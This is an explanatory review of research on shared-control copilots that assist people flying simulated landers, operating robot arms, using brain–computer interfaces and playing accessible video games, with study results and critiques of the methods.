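Reddy and colleagues first paired the copilot with simulated pilots made by impairing a program that plays well. The "laggy" pilot repeats its previous action 85% of the time. With the copilot, its success rate rose from 15% to 28.7% and its crash rate fell from 75% to 18.6%. The "noisy" pilot acts at random 30% of the time. With the copilot, its success rate rose from 15% to 24% and its crash rate fell from 70% to 16%.

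The copilot therefore reduced crashes much more than it increased successful landings. About 53% of the laggy pilot's assisted attempts ended in neither a crash nor a successful landing, because the craft came down in the wrong place or ran out of time. The copilot alone crashed in 15.6% of attempts but landed at the site in only 2.6%.

Twelve people each played 30 attempts alone and 30 with a copilot that had trained without a pilot and then adapted to that person's play. All twelve landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. They also landed more often than the copilot did alone, so their commands improved the result. However, the teams crashed more often than the copilot alone. A copilot that isn't given the landing site can avoid crashing by staying in the air, so its crash rate is low partly because it doesn't try to land.

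The conditions favoured the team in several ways. The standard game was too hard for people, so the researchers made the craft's legs more resistant to impact. They set the tolerance to 0.6 by judgement, to suit the game and an average player. In the simulations, the best tolerance was about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy pilots, but 0 for a "sensor" pilot that only fires the side thruster toward the site and ignores gravity.

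Whenever the player pressed no key, the tolerance also dropped to 0 and the copilot flew the craft by itself. A player who wanted both engines off had to press an extra key. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from moments when the copilot was flying alone. Participants found the copilot good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and too eager to stabilise the craft when they wanted to descend.

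Four people also flew a real quadrotor in a room with a motion-capture system. They had 30 seconds to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object the experimenters named, such as a red chair. The copilot received the pad's position but no information about the object. With its help, people succeeded significantly more often than they did alone, and more often than the copilot did alone.

In this test the tolerance was 1 when the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise. The drone therefore carried out either the person's exact command or the copilot's preferred action, which is trading control. People typically turned the camera toward the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad. The result supports this division of labour, but it provides little evidence about choosing the closest acceptable action, because the drone never used an intermediate tolerance.

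### Adding a small correction

Reddy and colleagues' rule works only for a short list of actions. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, gave players continuous control of the thrusters, and their copilot adds a correction to each command:

u = u_human + correction

If the person's thrust is 0.8 to the left and 0.2 upward, a correction of 0.3 to the right and 0.5 upward changes it to 0.5 to the left and 0.7 upward.

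The copilot learns the smallest corrections that keep the average reward above a set level. This reward penalises crashing, flying out of bounds and using fuel, and encourages slow, upright flight. It says nothing about the landing site, so the person alone decides where to go. Training minimises

average size of the corrections + λ × (required reward − actual reward)

and raises λ as long as the reward is too low. Without the first term, the copilot could prevent every crash by cancelling the person's commands and hovering. The requirement applies to the average over many attempts, so the copilot, unlike a safety filter, never checks whether a particular command is dangerous.

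Sixteen people tried this copilot in Lunar Lander and in a variant where they had to reach a floating target. They also played with a placebo that changed nothing, and were not told which was which. With the copilot, they landed successfully in about 90% of attempts. It also raised success rates in the variant, although it had never trained on that task. Schaff and Walter put the success rates of Reddy's participants between 30% and 80%, but they warn against a strict comparison because those participants used different controls and flew a craft with stronger legs.

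The benefit was smaller for another 16 people who flew a simulated quadrotor. Eleven crashed significantly less often, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. The copilot frequently overrode people's commands in order to keep the drone stable, and more attempts ran out of time.

### Pulling a command toward expert behaviour

In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a copilot without a reward or a practice partner. It learns from recordings of successful play with the landing site deleted. The copilot uses a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. In training, a program adds random noise to expert actions in many small steps, and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce an action that an expert might take in the current state.

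Such an action would ignore the person, so the copilot starts from the person's command instead. It adds only some of the noise:

noisy command = √k × command + √(1 − k) × random noise

Here k falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the number of steps increases. At k = 0.64, the result is 0.8 × command + 0.6 × noise. The network then removes the noise, which moves the command toward something an expert would do. The *forward diffusion ratio* is the fraction of the steps that the copilot runs. A ratio of 0 leaves the command unchanged, and a ratio of 1 erases it.

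Although this ratio resembles a blending weight, the method does not average two commands. In Trautman's example, a pillar blocks every direction within 12 degrees of straight ahead. Suppose the experts always steered 20 degrees left or right, and the person steers 10 degrees left, which would hit the pillar. To simplify, suppose also that the copilot adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 degrees to the person's direction, then picks the expert direction nearer to the result. It goes right 16% of the time. Both routes are safe, but more noise makes the copilot less likely to follow the person's choice of side. With a standard deviation of 30 degrees, it goes right 37% of the time.

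Yoneda and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulations. As the ratio increased, success rose and then fell, because the craft flew better but more often to the wrong place. At a ratio of 0.4, the copilot raised the laggy pilot's success in Lunar Lander from 21% to 75% and the noisy pilot's from 21% to 68%.

Seventeen people improved much less, from a success rate of 1.8% to 32.4%, and still crashed in 61% of their assisted attempts. In the simulations, when the pilot gave no commands, the same method landed at the site in 27% of attempts and crashed in 19%. If the settings were similar, the people's commands added little to the success rate and caused many crashes. The study with people did not test the copilot alone, so this is unconfirmed.

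Using a real robot arm, 14 people had to place a ring on one of two posts while watching a video feed. With the copilot, their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and they needed about 31% fewer steps. The task was easy enough that most people could do it alone, so the main gain was in speed.

Removing noise step by step takes time, so *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the diffusion model with a *consistency model*, which produces the final action in one step. It first trains an ordinary diffusion model as a teacher. The consistency model then learns to give the same final action from any two neighbouring points on the teacher's path. *FlashBack* treats the person's command as an expert action that already contains noise, so it adds none. In the pillar example, a command of 10 degrees left would therefore always become 20 degrees left.

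With the laggy pilot in Lunar Lander, the consistency model took 0.92 milliseconds per action and succeeded in 87.7% of attempts. The diffusion model took 13.62 milliseconds and succeeded in 75.7%. Speed alone probably does not explain the difference in success, because both models act within the 20 milliseconds the game allows between updates. The consistency model helped a "slow" pilot less than the diffusion model did. This pilot gives the right commands at about half strength. The consistency model raised its success rate from 75% to 80%, whereas the diffusion model raised it to 93%. The consistency model may leave weak commands nearly unchanged because they resemble the gentle ones an expert sometimes gives.

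Ten people used the consistency model to insert pegs with a real robot arm, seeing the scene only through a side camera. They succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts (83.3%), compared with 40 of 60 (66.7%) without help. This difference would be barely significant if all the attempts were independent, but attempts by the same person are not. Sun and colleagues could not get the diffusion model to work reliably on this task, so the participants did not compare the two models.

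### Intervening only when every goal benefits

A diffusion copilot with a fixed ratio alters good commands as well as bad ones. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), which carries out a diffusion copilot's action only when that action is better than the person's for every possible goal. IDA compares the two actions using action values from an expert program that trained with the goal visible.

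Suppose the craft could land at a site on the left, in the middle or on the right. The person's command would tip it over, and has values of 20, 10 and 5 for the three sites. The copilot's action has higher values for all three sites, at 40, 50 and 45, so it replaces the command. Now suppose the person steers left instead, with values of 60, 30 and 10, and the copilot's action has values of 40, 50 and 60. The person's command stands because it is better for the left site.

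The rule has no tolerance to tune, but it ignores how much better or worse the copilot's action is than the person's. The copilot steps in when its action is slightly better for all nine sites used in the study, but not when its action is far better for eight and slightly worse for the ninth, even if the person's earlier commands make the ninth very unlikely. McMahan and colleagues suggest that future work remove improbable goals.

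Eight people played Lunar Lander in each of three modes without knowing which one was active.

| Outcome | Alone | Diffusion copilot always active | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the site | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

IDA nearly eliminated the time-outs and wrong landings but led to more crashes than the copilot that was always active. Reddy and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared a human-copilot team with a copilot alone. Participants felt that their commands influenced the craft about as much with IDA as without help, and clearly more than with the always-active copilot.

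The gap was wider in a task where a simulated two-jointed arm had to reach precise targets. An expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute both alone and with IDA, but none with the constant copilot, which could not determine the target's exact position. IDA raised the noisy pilot's rate from 1.6 to 3.3.

McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA performs at least as well as the pilot when the pilot is nearly perfect, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot's actions are nearly the worst possible. The theorem does not cover the range between these extremes, where most people fall. The comparison also relies on values calculated as if the expert program will fly the craft from the next moment on. But the same person keeps flying, so an action that is good for an expert may be risky for that person.

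The expert program landed successfully every time when it received the landing site, so a player who could click on the site would do better with full autonomy than with IDA. IDA is useful only where people cannot state their goal or want to fly the craft themselves.

### The simulated person in training

Schaff and Walter trained their copilot for 100 million game updates, which would take a human player 23 days without a break. They therefore compared three simulated training partners. Two were the usual laggy and noisy pilots. For the third, they recorded nine people and trained a neural network to imitate each one. These imitation pilots landed in 0.3% of attempts and crashed in nearly all the others.

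| Copilot's training partner | Success and crashes with the noisy pilot | Success and crashes with the imitation pilots |
|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 20%, 79% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
| Laggy pilot | 49%, 50% | 0.9%, 98.8% |
| Noisy pilot | 87%, 4% | 14.7%, 48.1% |
| Imitation pilots | 60%, 16% | 0.3%, 1.5% |

The copilot trained with the noisy pilot had the best success rates, and it helped the laggy pilot more than the copilot trained with the laggy pilot did. Schaff and Walter suggest that random actions expose a copilot to a wider range of situations. But only the copilot trained with the imitation pilots could keep those pilots from crashing, so Schaff and Walter tested that one with people. It had never helped the imitation pilots land, yet people landed with it 90% of the time. Its simulated success rates were therefore a poor guide to its value, although the study did not show how people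 would have done with the other copilots.

Training with the wrong partner can also make a copilot harmful. In the quadrotor simulation, the laggy pilot reached its target in 68% of attempts alone but only 6% with the copilot trained with it. That copilot reduced crashes from 23% to less than 1%, mainly by holding the drone steady.

Reddy and colleagues had found a different kind of mismatch. Their sensor pilot succeeded in 46% of attempts with a copilot that had trained with it, but in at most 10% with other copilots. The sensor pilot's commands only point toward the landing site, whereas the laggy and noisy pilots try to fly the craft, so the same command means different things from different pilots. In the paper's main experiment, the sensor pilot succeeded in only 6% of attempts with its matching copilot, so these figures seem to depend heavily on the details of training. For the laggy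 pilot, a copilot that had trained alone did about as well as one that had trained with it.

### Practising against five minutes of recordings

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, based the copilot's training partner more directly on human data. They recorded less than five minutes of people operating a real robot arm. In simulation, a *nearest-neighbour* model finds recorded commands close to the gripper's position, picks one at random and replays the commands that followed it. It also adds bursts of noise, because the copilot's corrections may take the arm to places that the recordings do not cover. In such places, the model still gives commands that a person once gave, whereas a neural network that imitates the person has to extrapolate.

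The copilot adds corrections to these commands, as in Schaff and Walter's method. The researchers trained a separate copilot for each of three assembly tasks and tested it with several simulated pilots. The table shows average progress in screwing a nut onto a bolt, where 1 means the pilot finished.

| Copilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot | Expert pilot | Neural imitation pilot | Nearest-neighbour pilot |
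|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Trained with the neural imitation pilot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Trained with the nearest-neighbour pilot | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

Even the expert pilot made no progress with the copilot that trained with the neural imitation pilot. The other copilot helped all five pilots, but it helped its own training partner most. Progress was 0.81 with that partner and 0.21 with the neural imitation pilot, although both pilots learned from human recordings. In a peg-insertion task, this copilot reduced the expert pilot's progress from 0.99 to 0.93. The expert, laggy and noisy pilots are also not fully independent tests, because the researchers built them from successful runs with this copilot.

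Sixteen people then used the copilot on the real arm. Twelve beginners meshed gears or inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. The copilot raised success rates in all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nuts, and participants reported a lower workload. It helped most with what people find hard to judge through a remote interface. For instance, it held the gripper in a good position above a peg but left the person to decide when to close it. Participants knew which mode they were using and had read that the copilot would correct their errors, which may have influenced their ratings.

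The assisted runs were also better for training autonomous robots. Sha and colleagues trained one policy on successful gear-meshing runs with the copilot and another on the same number of runs without it. The policy trained on assisted runs inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts, while the other never succeeded. Assisted runs contain fewer abrupt corrections, so they are easier to imitate.

The nearest-neighbour model assumes that people act the same way with the copilot as they did in the recordings. Sha and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and earlier studies give reason to doubt it. Dragan and Srinivasa's students moved less precisely when the robot helped more, and Reddy's quadrotor pilots stopped steering once the camera faced the right way. Recordings made before the copilot existed don't capture such changes. Sha and colleagues suggest updating the model while people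 use the copilot.

### A copilot that controls only stiffness

A copilot can partly avoid this problem by not changing the person's movements. *Stiffness Copilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the person control the position of a robot's hand while a policy sets how firmly the arm holds that position. The arm behaves like a spring, as the motorised steering wheel does. If the person commands a position 1 centimetre inside a solid surface, an arm with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre presses on the surface with 30 newtons, while one with a stiffness of 300 presses with only 3. A softer arm is safer but responds more slowly.

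The policy chooses a stiffness between these limits for each direction, using images from a camera on the robot's wrist. When the person opens a cabinet, for example, the arm is stiff in the direction the door swings and soft in the others. To train the policy, one of the researchers performed each task 16 times in simulation. A program measured the contact forces and labelled the directions in which the arm should be soft, which were those where the surroundings resisted strongly. The policy learned to predict these labels from the images, so training needed no simulated pilot.

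Eighteen people tried it on three tasks and compared it with an arm of constant low or high stiffness.

| | Low stiffness | Stiffness Copilot | High stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a vase: success, peak force | 76%, 61 N | 87%, 59 N | 24%, 117 N |
| Inserting a peg: success, peak force | 67%, 49 N | 81%, 33 N | 70%, 81 N |
| Opening a door: success, peak force | 83%, 41 N | 70%, 64 N | 31%, 101 N |
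| Felt control | 4.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the copilot is about as safe as low stiffness and as fast as high stiffness. The vase and peg results fit this conclusion well. In door opening, however, people succeeded less often with the copilot than at low stiffness, and the peak force was about 55% higher, although their successful attempts averaged 15 seconds instead of 25.

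People felt more in control with the copilot than with either constant setting, perhaps because it never changed where they told the hand to go. The study did not test a constant medium stiffness, which might have given some of the same benefit. The copilot condition also used a medium stiffness for rotation, while the other two used a low and a high one. Part of the copilot's advantage may therefore have come from a better fixed setting rather than from the policy.

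## Brain–computer interfaces with an AI copilot

In a brain–computer interface (BCI), electrodes record electrical activity in the brain, and a program called a *decoder* estimates from it which movement the person intends. The copilot therefore receives only an estimate of the person's command, whereas a joystick would give it the actual command, even if the person steered badly. The estimate may be little better than a guess. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), decoders that had to tell two imagined movements apart were right 59% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

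A copilot that can find and grasp objects by itself can make up for much of this noise. It also makes success harder to interpret, because the copilot may be performing most of the task.

### Blending close to the object

In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (2016), Downey, Weiss and colleagues worked with two people who had paralysed limbs and electrodes implanted in the brain. Neither person's electrodes gave a good signal. The woman's had been in her motor cortex, which controls movement, for 31 months. She had once controlled up to ten independent movements of a robot arm and hand, but by then could control only four: three directions of travel, and opening or closing the hand. The man's electrodes were in areas behind the motor cortex, including one that processes touch.

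The decoder assumed that the firing rate f at each electrode (strictly, its square root) depends on the intended velocities:

f = b₀ + Σ bᵢ·vᵢ

The sum covers the four movements, and each vᵢ is the intended velocity of one of them. To find the constants b, the researchers had participants watch the arm move while trying to move it themselves. With these constants, the decoder could calculate the intended velocities from the firing rates.

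A depth camera recognised objects by comparing the scene with stored models. Each model came with hand positions that would give a stable grasp, and each position had an imaginary cone around it, 25 centimetres long and widening away from the object. Outside the cone, the person had full control of the hand's path. Inside it, the program blended the person's command with its own. Downey and colleagues attach α to the person's command. With α as the machine's share, their rule is

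α = 1/(1 + exp(11.6·D − 6.9))

where D runs from 0 at the grasp position to 1 at the far end of the cone. The machine's share is about 8% at 20 centimetres, 49% at 15 and 91% at 10. At the grasp position it is 99.9%, and the arm waits for the person's command to close the hand. A person can cancel the help by steering out of the cone, but the formula makes this much easier near the wide end.

In the main task, the participants moved cubes onto a box. The woman succeeded in 78% of 36 attempts with assistance and 22% of 36 without. The man succeeded in 46% of 24 attempts with assistance and never without it. Both rated the task much easier with assistance. In successful assisted attempts, the program was helping for about half the time, mostly while the hand approached the cube.

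A second task gives better evidence that the brain signal mattered. The researchers placed two cubes 10 centimetres apart and told the man, but not the robot, which one to lift. He lifted the correct cube in 22 of 24 attempts with assistance and 11 of 24 without. He lifted the wrong cube only once with assistance, whereas a robot choosing at random would have lifted it about half the time.

### Copilots for signals from the scalp

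Implants require brain surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) avoids this by recording through electrodes in a cap, but the signal is weaker and noisier. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Johannes Lee and colleagues (2025) added copilots to an EEG interface. Three of the four participants had no motor impairments and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

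Their decoder has two stages, according to the abstract of the accompanying dataset, *Data* (2025). A neural network first extracts features from the EEG. A Kalman filter then produces a steady velocity by combining each noisy new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. Participants controlled the decoder by performing or attempting particular actions, such as moving the left leg.

Eye movements also produce electrical signals that an EEG cap picks up, so a decoder could learn to follow a person's gaze instead of the intended action. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues varied where the instructions appeared on the screen during training. "Left leg", for example, could appear in any of eight places, so the direction of gaze did not indicate the correct action. After training, they could not reliably recover the target's position from the network's internal state.

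In the first task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle and held it there for half a second. The copilot was a neural network with a memory of earlier moments, trained by reinforcement learning. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) explains that the copilots infer the goal from the brain signal, previous movements and context. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, performance with the copilot was 3.9 times as high as without it for the paralysed participant, and 2.1 times as high for the other participants.

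In the second task, participants had 40 seconds of movement time to put one block on a cross using a real robot arm. The table held four blocks and four crosses, which a vision program located in the camera image. The copilot inferred the target from how close the gripper was. When the participant brought the gripper within 2.5 centimetres of an available block or cross, the arm automatically picked up or put down a block.

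| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed from the waist down | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer version of the task, participants moved all four blocks in a given order and could correct mistakes. UCLA Samueli reports that the paralysed participant finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it.

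These results come from people whose signals the researchers could already decode. Lee and colleagues tested two more people with paralysed legs for a day but did not continue, because attempted leg movements did not change their EEG enough, though they note that other actions might have worked. The man who took part could presumably have used a joystick, and the interface may work differently for people who cannot move their arms. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, calls the work a proof of concept, with a single patient and tasks that do not represent daily life.

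### What the copilot could do alone

If the brain signal were useless and every trial named one block and one cross, a copilot choosing at random would be right roughly once in 16 trials, or twice in 32. The paralysed participant succeeded ten times, far more than that. The true baseline could differ somewhat, since a gripper moving at random would reach some blocks more easily than others. The other three participants placed 25 blocks in 80 attempts without a copilot, so their signals clearly carried information.

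In the cursor task, speed is better evidence than success that the person is choosing the target. A trial ended when the cursor had rested on the correct target or after 24 seconds, and resting on a wrong target only used up time. A program could ignore the brain signal, visit all eight targets in turn and pause for half a second at each. It would need to move at only about 2.6 centimetres per second to hit the correct target every time.

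A direct test is to swap in a different brain signal and see whether the robot's behaviour changes. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with recordings from monkeys' brains and a simulated arm. The system takes one brief sample of brain activity, and a learned policy then uses cameras to carry out the whole grasp. Three cubes stood in three of seven possible directions. The policy had trained on grasps of every cube in each layout, so the images alone could not show which cube to take.

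With the matching brain signal, the arm approached the intended cube in all 30 scenes and lifted it in 27. When Li and colleagues substituted a recording made for another direction, the arm never lifted the original cube. Sixteen of the substitutes pointed to a different cube, and the arm lifted that cube in 13 cases and nothing in the other three. The brain signal therefore determined which cube the arm chose, while the policy handled the rest of the task.

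However, implanted electrodes gave a much clearer signal than EEG does. The decoder identified the correct one of seven directions about 91% of the time. No person or animal controlled the arm during the test, and a wrong choice would have lasted for the whole attempt. Making the same substitution with human EEG would show how much a copilot's success depends on the person using it.

### When other signals do the work

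Many interfaces combine EEG with signals that are easier to read. In *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) used an eye tracker to set the direction of a robot arm. The EEG set only the arm's speed, which rose with the decoder's confidence that the person was imagining a push. Blending the person's commands with the robot's own reduced failures, time and effort for healthy users.

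Douglas and colleagues tested 30 healthy adults in 15 pairs. Each person had a simulated robot in a shared kitchen, and each pair had ten minutes to bring both people the correct food and drink. They did this at three levels of autonomy. In *assisted teleoperation*, people drove the robot with their gaze, looked at an object to select it, and used EEG to choose between two actions. *Shared autonomy* was the same except that the robot drove itself to whichever landmark they looked at. In *full automation*, people used EEG to choose a meal and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

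| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Shared autonomy and full automation both did significantly better than assisted teleoperation, but the difference between 12 and 10 successes was not significant. Douglas and colleagues warn that the comparison depends on the inputs, because people could select objects by gaze in shared autonomy but not in full automation.

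The EEG may have contributed very little. At every level, people could clench their jaw to cancel a choice, and the robot would then carry out the other option. The system recognised clenches with 96% accuracy, so people who clenched whenever they saw the wrong option would get the right one about 96% of the time, even if the EEG decoder guessed at random.

The success rate of full automation fits this explanation. Each pair had to make four correct choices, which at 59% accuracy would happen only 12% of the time. The system waited for three matching results in a row before accepting a choice, but this would raise the figure to only about 25%, even if successive results were independent. The actual success rate was 67%, so jaw clenches probably corrected many of the decoder's mistakes.

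### Assistance and the sense of agency

Douglas and colleagues also measured agency with a questionnaire, the Sense of Agency Rating Scale. Participants' sense of control differed across the three levels (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The difference closest to significance was a higher rating for shared autonomy than for full automation (p = 0.065). The paper's introduction describes agency as significantly worse in assisted teleoperation, but these tests do not support that claim. Participants generally preferred full automation, which they also found the least demanding.

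Stronger evidence that assistance lowers the sense of agency comes from a joystick study without a BCI. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm to a can with the assistance level α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. After each attempt, participants rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Ratings on all four fell as α rose. The arm also took shorter paths at high α, so agency and path length were positively correlated (r = 0.52). Because α affected both measures, this correlation does not mean that people enjoy inefficient paths.

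People can accept help even when it lowers their sense of agency. Later in the study, participants set α themselves with a dial. They chose no assistance in only 5% of 192 attempts and nearly full assistance in 20%. In just over half, α stayed at or near 0.5, where the dial started, and many participants may have left it alone.

People who need an assistive arm may have different preferences. The users who preferred manual control in the study by Kim and colleagues had spinal cord injuries. Collier and colleagues point out that these users had this preference after three weeks, even though full autonomy took significantly less effort.

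Researchers can also measure the sense of agency indirectly. People tend to judge the delay between their own action and its result as shorter than it was, an effect called *intentional binding*. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants estimated the delay between pressing a button and learning whether they had avoided another aircraft. The participants' estimates grew longer as more of the task was automated, which suggests a weaker sense of agency.

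Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found the opposite over most of the range of automation levels. Across two experiments, 60 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a program reduced their errors by a set percentage, and they rated their control on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings were higher with 33% automation than with none. At 66% they did not differ significantly from ratings without automation, and with full automation they were lower. In the second experiment, ratings began to decline above 90%.

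The type of assistance may explain the difference. Ueda and colleagues' program moved the cursor toward a target participants were already trying to follow, and they did not know they were being helped. Collier and colleagues' participants knew the robot was assisting and could see the arm depart from the direction they had commanded. Collier and colleagues suggest using the angle between the commanded direction and the arm's actual direction as a running estimate of one part of the sense of agency.

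That estimate may work less well for a BCI, because the decoded command can differ from what the person intended. A copilot that overrides a decoding error may bring the movement closer to that intention. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found that the sense of agency generally fell when the visible result differed from the decoded brain activity, but they treat feedback that corrects poor control as an exception.

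BCI users may also have a weaker sense of agency to begin with, so they would have less to lose when an AI copilot shares control. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven users of an EEG interface reported only partial or low control, and some thought the computer was responsible for part of what happened.

Fake successes can raise the feeling of control. *Mine Works Better* describes an experiment in which people controlled a robotic avatar through a BCI. When the avatar responded correctly 80% of the time, they rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers raised the rate to 90% by adding fake successes, the rating rose to 4.6. In other experiments, people felt some agency even when their brain activity had no effect. Because a high agency rating cannot show that a copilot is following the person's brain signal, substitution tests like Li and colleagues'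 are necessary.

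## Video games and chess played jointly by a person and a program

Many people with motor impairments can give clear commands, but too few for some video games. An action game may require a player to steer with one thumb, aim with the other and press several buttons at once. In *partial automation*, the player keeps the inputs they can manage and a program supplies the rest. A copilot for a brain–computer interface instead corrects garbled commands.

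Players shared controls with each other long before programs could help. According to OneSwitch's *Team Play*, the Atari version of *Space Invaders* had partnership games by 1980 that split the controls between two joysticks. Microsoft's Xbox and Sony's PlayStation 5 now let two people with separate controllers act as a single player. *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Xbox feature, Controller Assist, adds the two players' inputs. If one steers fully left and the other fully right, the car drives straight, as Trautman's wheelchair does when the two inputs have equal weights.

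Ahmetovic and colleagues (2025) found that people with disabilities can play some games only by sharing control with another person, which requires someone willing to help. A program that shares control is always available. In Nintendo's *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe*, one setting steers the kart back when it is about to leave the track, and another holds down the accelerator.

### Four dimensions of shared control

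*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) surveys 55 shared control systems, from games to surgical robots, and classifies them along four dimensions. One example is *Zac - O Esquilo*, a version of the arcade game *Frogger* for people who can press only one button. The player controls when the character moves, and the program controls the direction.

| Dimension | Categories | *Zac - O Esquilo* |
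|---|---|---|
| AI role: who does what, and when | Supportive (helps with the person's tasks), delegated (the person can hand tasks over), cooptable (the person can take over the program's tasks), reciprocal (both of these), complementary (the program has tasks the person never does) | Complementary |
| Supervision: who corrects whom | By the AI, by the human, mutual, unsupervised | Unsupervised |
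| Influence: who responds to the other's actions | Interpreted (the program does), guided (the person does), codependent (both do), independent (neither does) | Independent |
| Mediation: how two commands become one | Combined, selected | Combined |

"Selected" mediation corresponds to switching. "Combined" mediation includes blending but also covers games like *Zac - O Esquilo*, where the player supplies the timing and the program supplies the direction, so nothing is averaged. The scheme gives each game a single label, which can hide differences within a game. For example, Cimolino and Graham classify *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe* as supervised by the AI. That label fits the steering setting, which works like a safety filter, but not the accelerator setting, which never corrects the player.

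They also expected problems with games like *Zac - O Esquilo*. Players may not understand the program's part of the task, and may get frustrated when it does something they dislike and cannot influence.

### Players' experience and confusion

The same research group, at Queen's University in Canada, tested partial automation in a hospital. EQUIS Lab's *Improving Accessibility through Partial Automation* reports that six people with spinal cord injuries and very different motor abilities could all play two rehabilitation games. The games have three inputs: movement, direction and action. Players normally provide movement by pedalling an exercise machine, but only two of the six could pedal, according to a summary of Cimolino, Askari and Graham (2021) in *Beyond Fun*. A motor moved the other participants' legs.

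A photograph in Cimolino's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Accessibility of Digital Games Using Partial Automation* (2023), shows a man with paraplegia controlling direction and action with a gamepad while the AI copilot provides movement. A woman with tetraplegia uses a joystick and a bite switch. Participants valued being able to fit the controls and the assistance to their own abilities, but the AI's behaviour confused some of them. The study's six participants are enough to show that partial automation can let someone play a game they otherwise could not, but too few to estimate how many others it would help.

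Cimolino, Chen and colleagues then studied this confusion in *Automation Confusion* (2023). They asked ten adults who rarely or never played video games to try two games for about 15 minutes each while thinking aloud. Both games used only the spacebar.

*Ninja Showdown* resembles rock, paper, scissors, with swords beating bombs, bombs beating darts, and darts beating swords. The opponent reveals a weapon first. The player can then press the spacebar to use the sword, or let the program choose the bomb or the dart. A thought bubble shows which one the program will use. The automation removes two buttons but makes the decision slightly harder, because the player can no longer win every round. If the opponent has a sword and the program would use a bomb, the best the player can do is choose the sword and draw.

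In the other game, a version of *Spelunky*, an explorer runs and jumps through caves automatically. Pressing the spacebar makes the explorer use a whip, a rope or a bomb, whichever the program has selected.

Nine of the ten participants were confused at least once about how a game was controlled. Many took credit for the program's actions. One woman thought the "b" key produced the bomb, and a bomb happened to appear when she pressed it. If the program chose between bomb and dart at random, her false theory would seem correct half the time. Five people believed at some point that they could make the explorer jump. Another participant pressed the left or right side of the spacebar to guide the explorer, and it sometimes went in the intended direction.

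The opposite mistake also occurred. A participant who expected a bomb and got a sword began to doubt that she controlled either ninja. Another felt so uninvolved that she pressed the spacebar constantly and often did not notice when she lost.

Both games had tutorials and on-screen cues meant to prevent such mistakes, but the cues also caused new ones. Five participants believed the thought bubble predicted the opponent's weapon. The people who understood the games best alternated between pressing the button and waiting, so they could compare what happened with and without it.

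Cimolino and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had not been told about MCAS, as a case of the same problem with much higher stakes. Their study had no group that played without automation, so some of the confusion may have been what any beginner experiences with an unfamiliar game.

### Aim assistance

In aim assistance, the player and the program control the same input, unlike in the automation in *Zac - O Esquilo*. Many console shooting games include it because aiming with a thumbstick is difficult. *Gekku Aim*, a game for children with cerebral palsy, uses a strong form. When the player aims near an enemy and fires, the program replaces the player's direction with the exact direction of the nearest enemy. Cimolino and Graham classify this as supportive, supervised by the AI, interpreted and selected.

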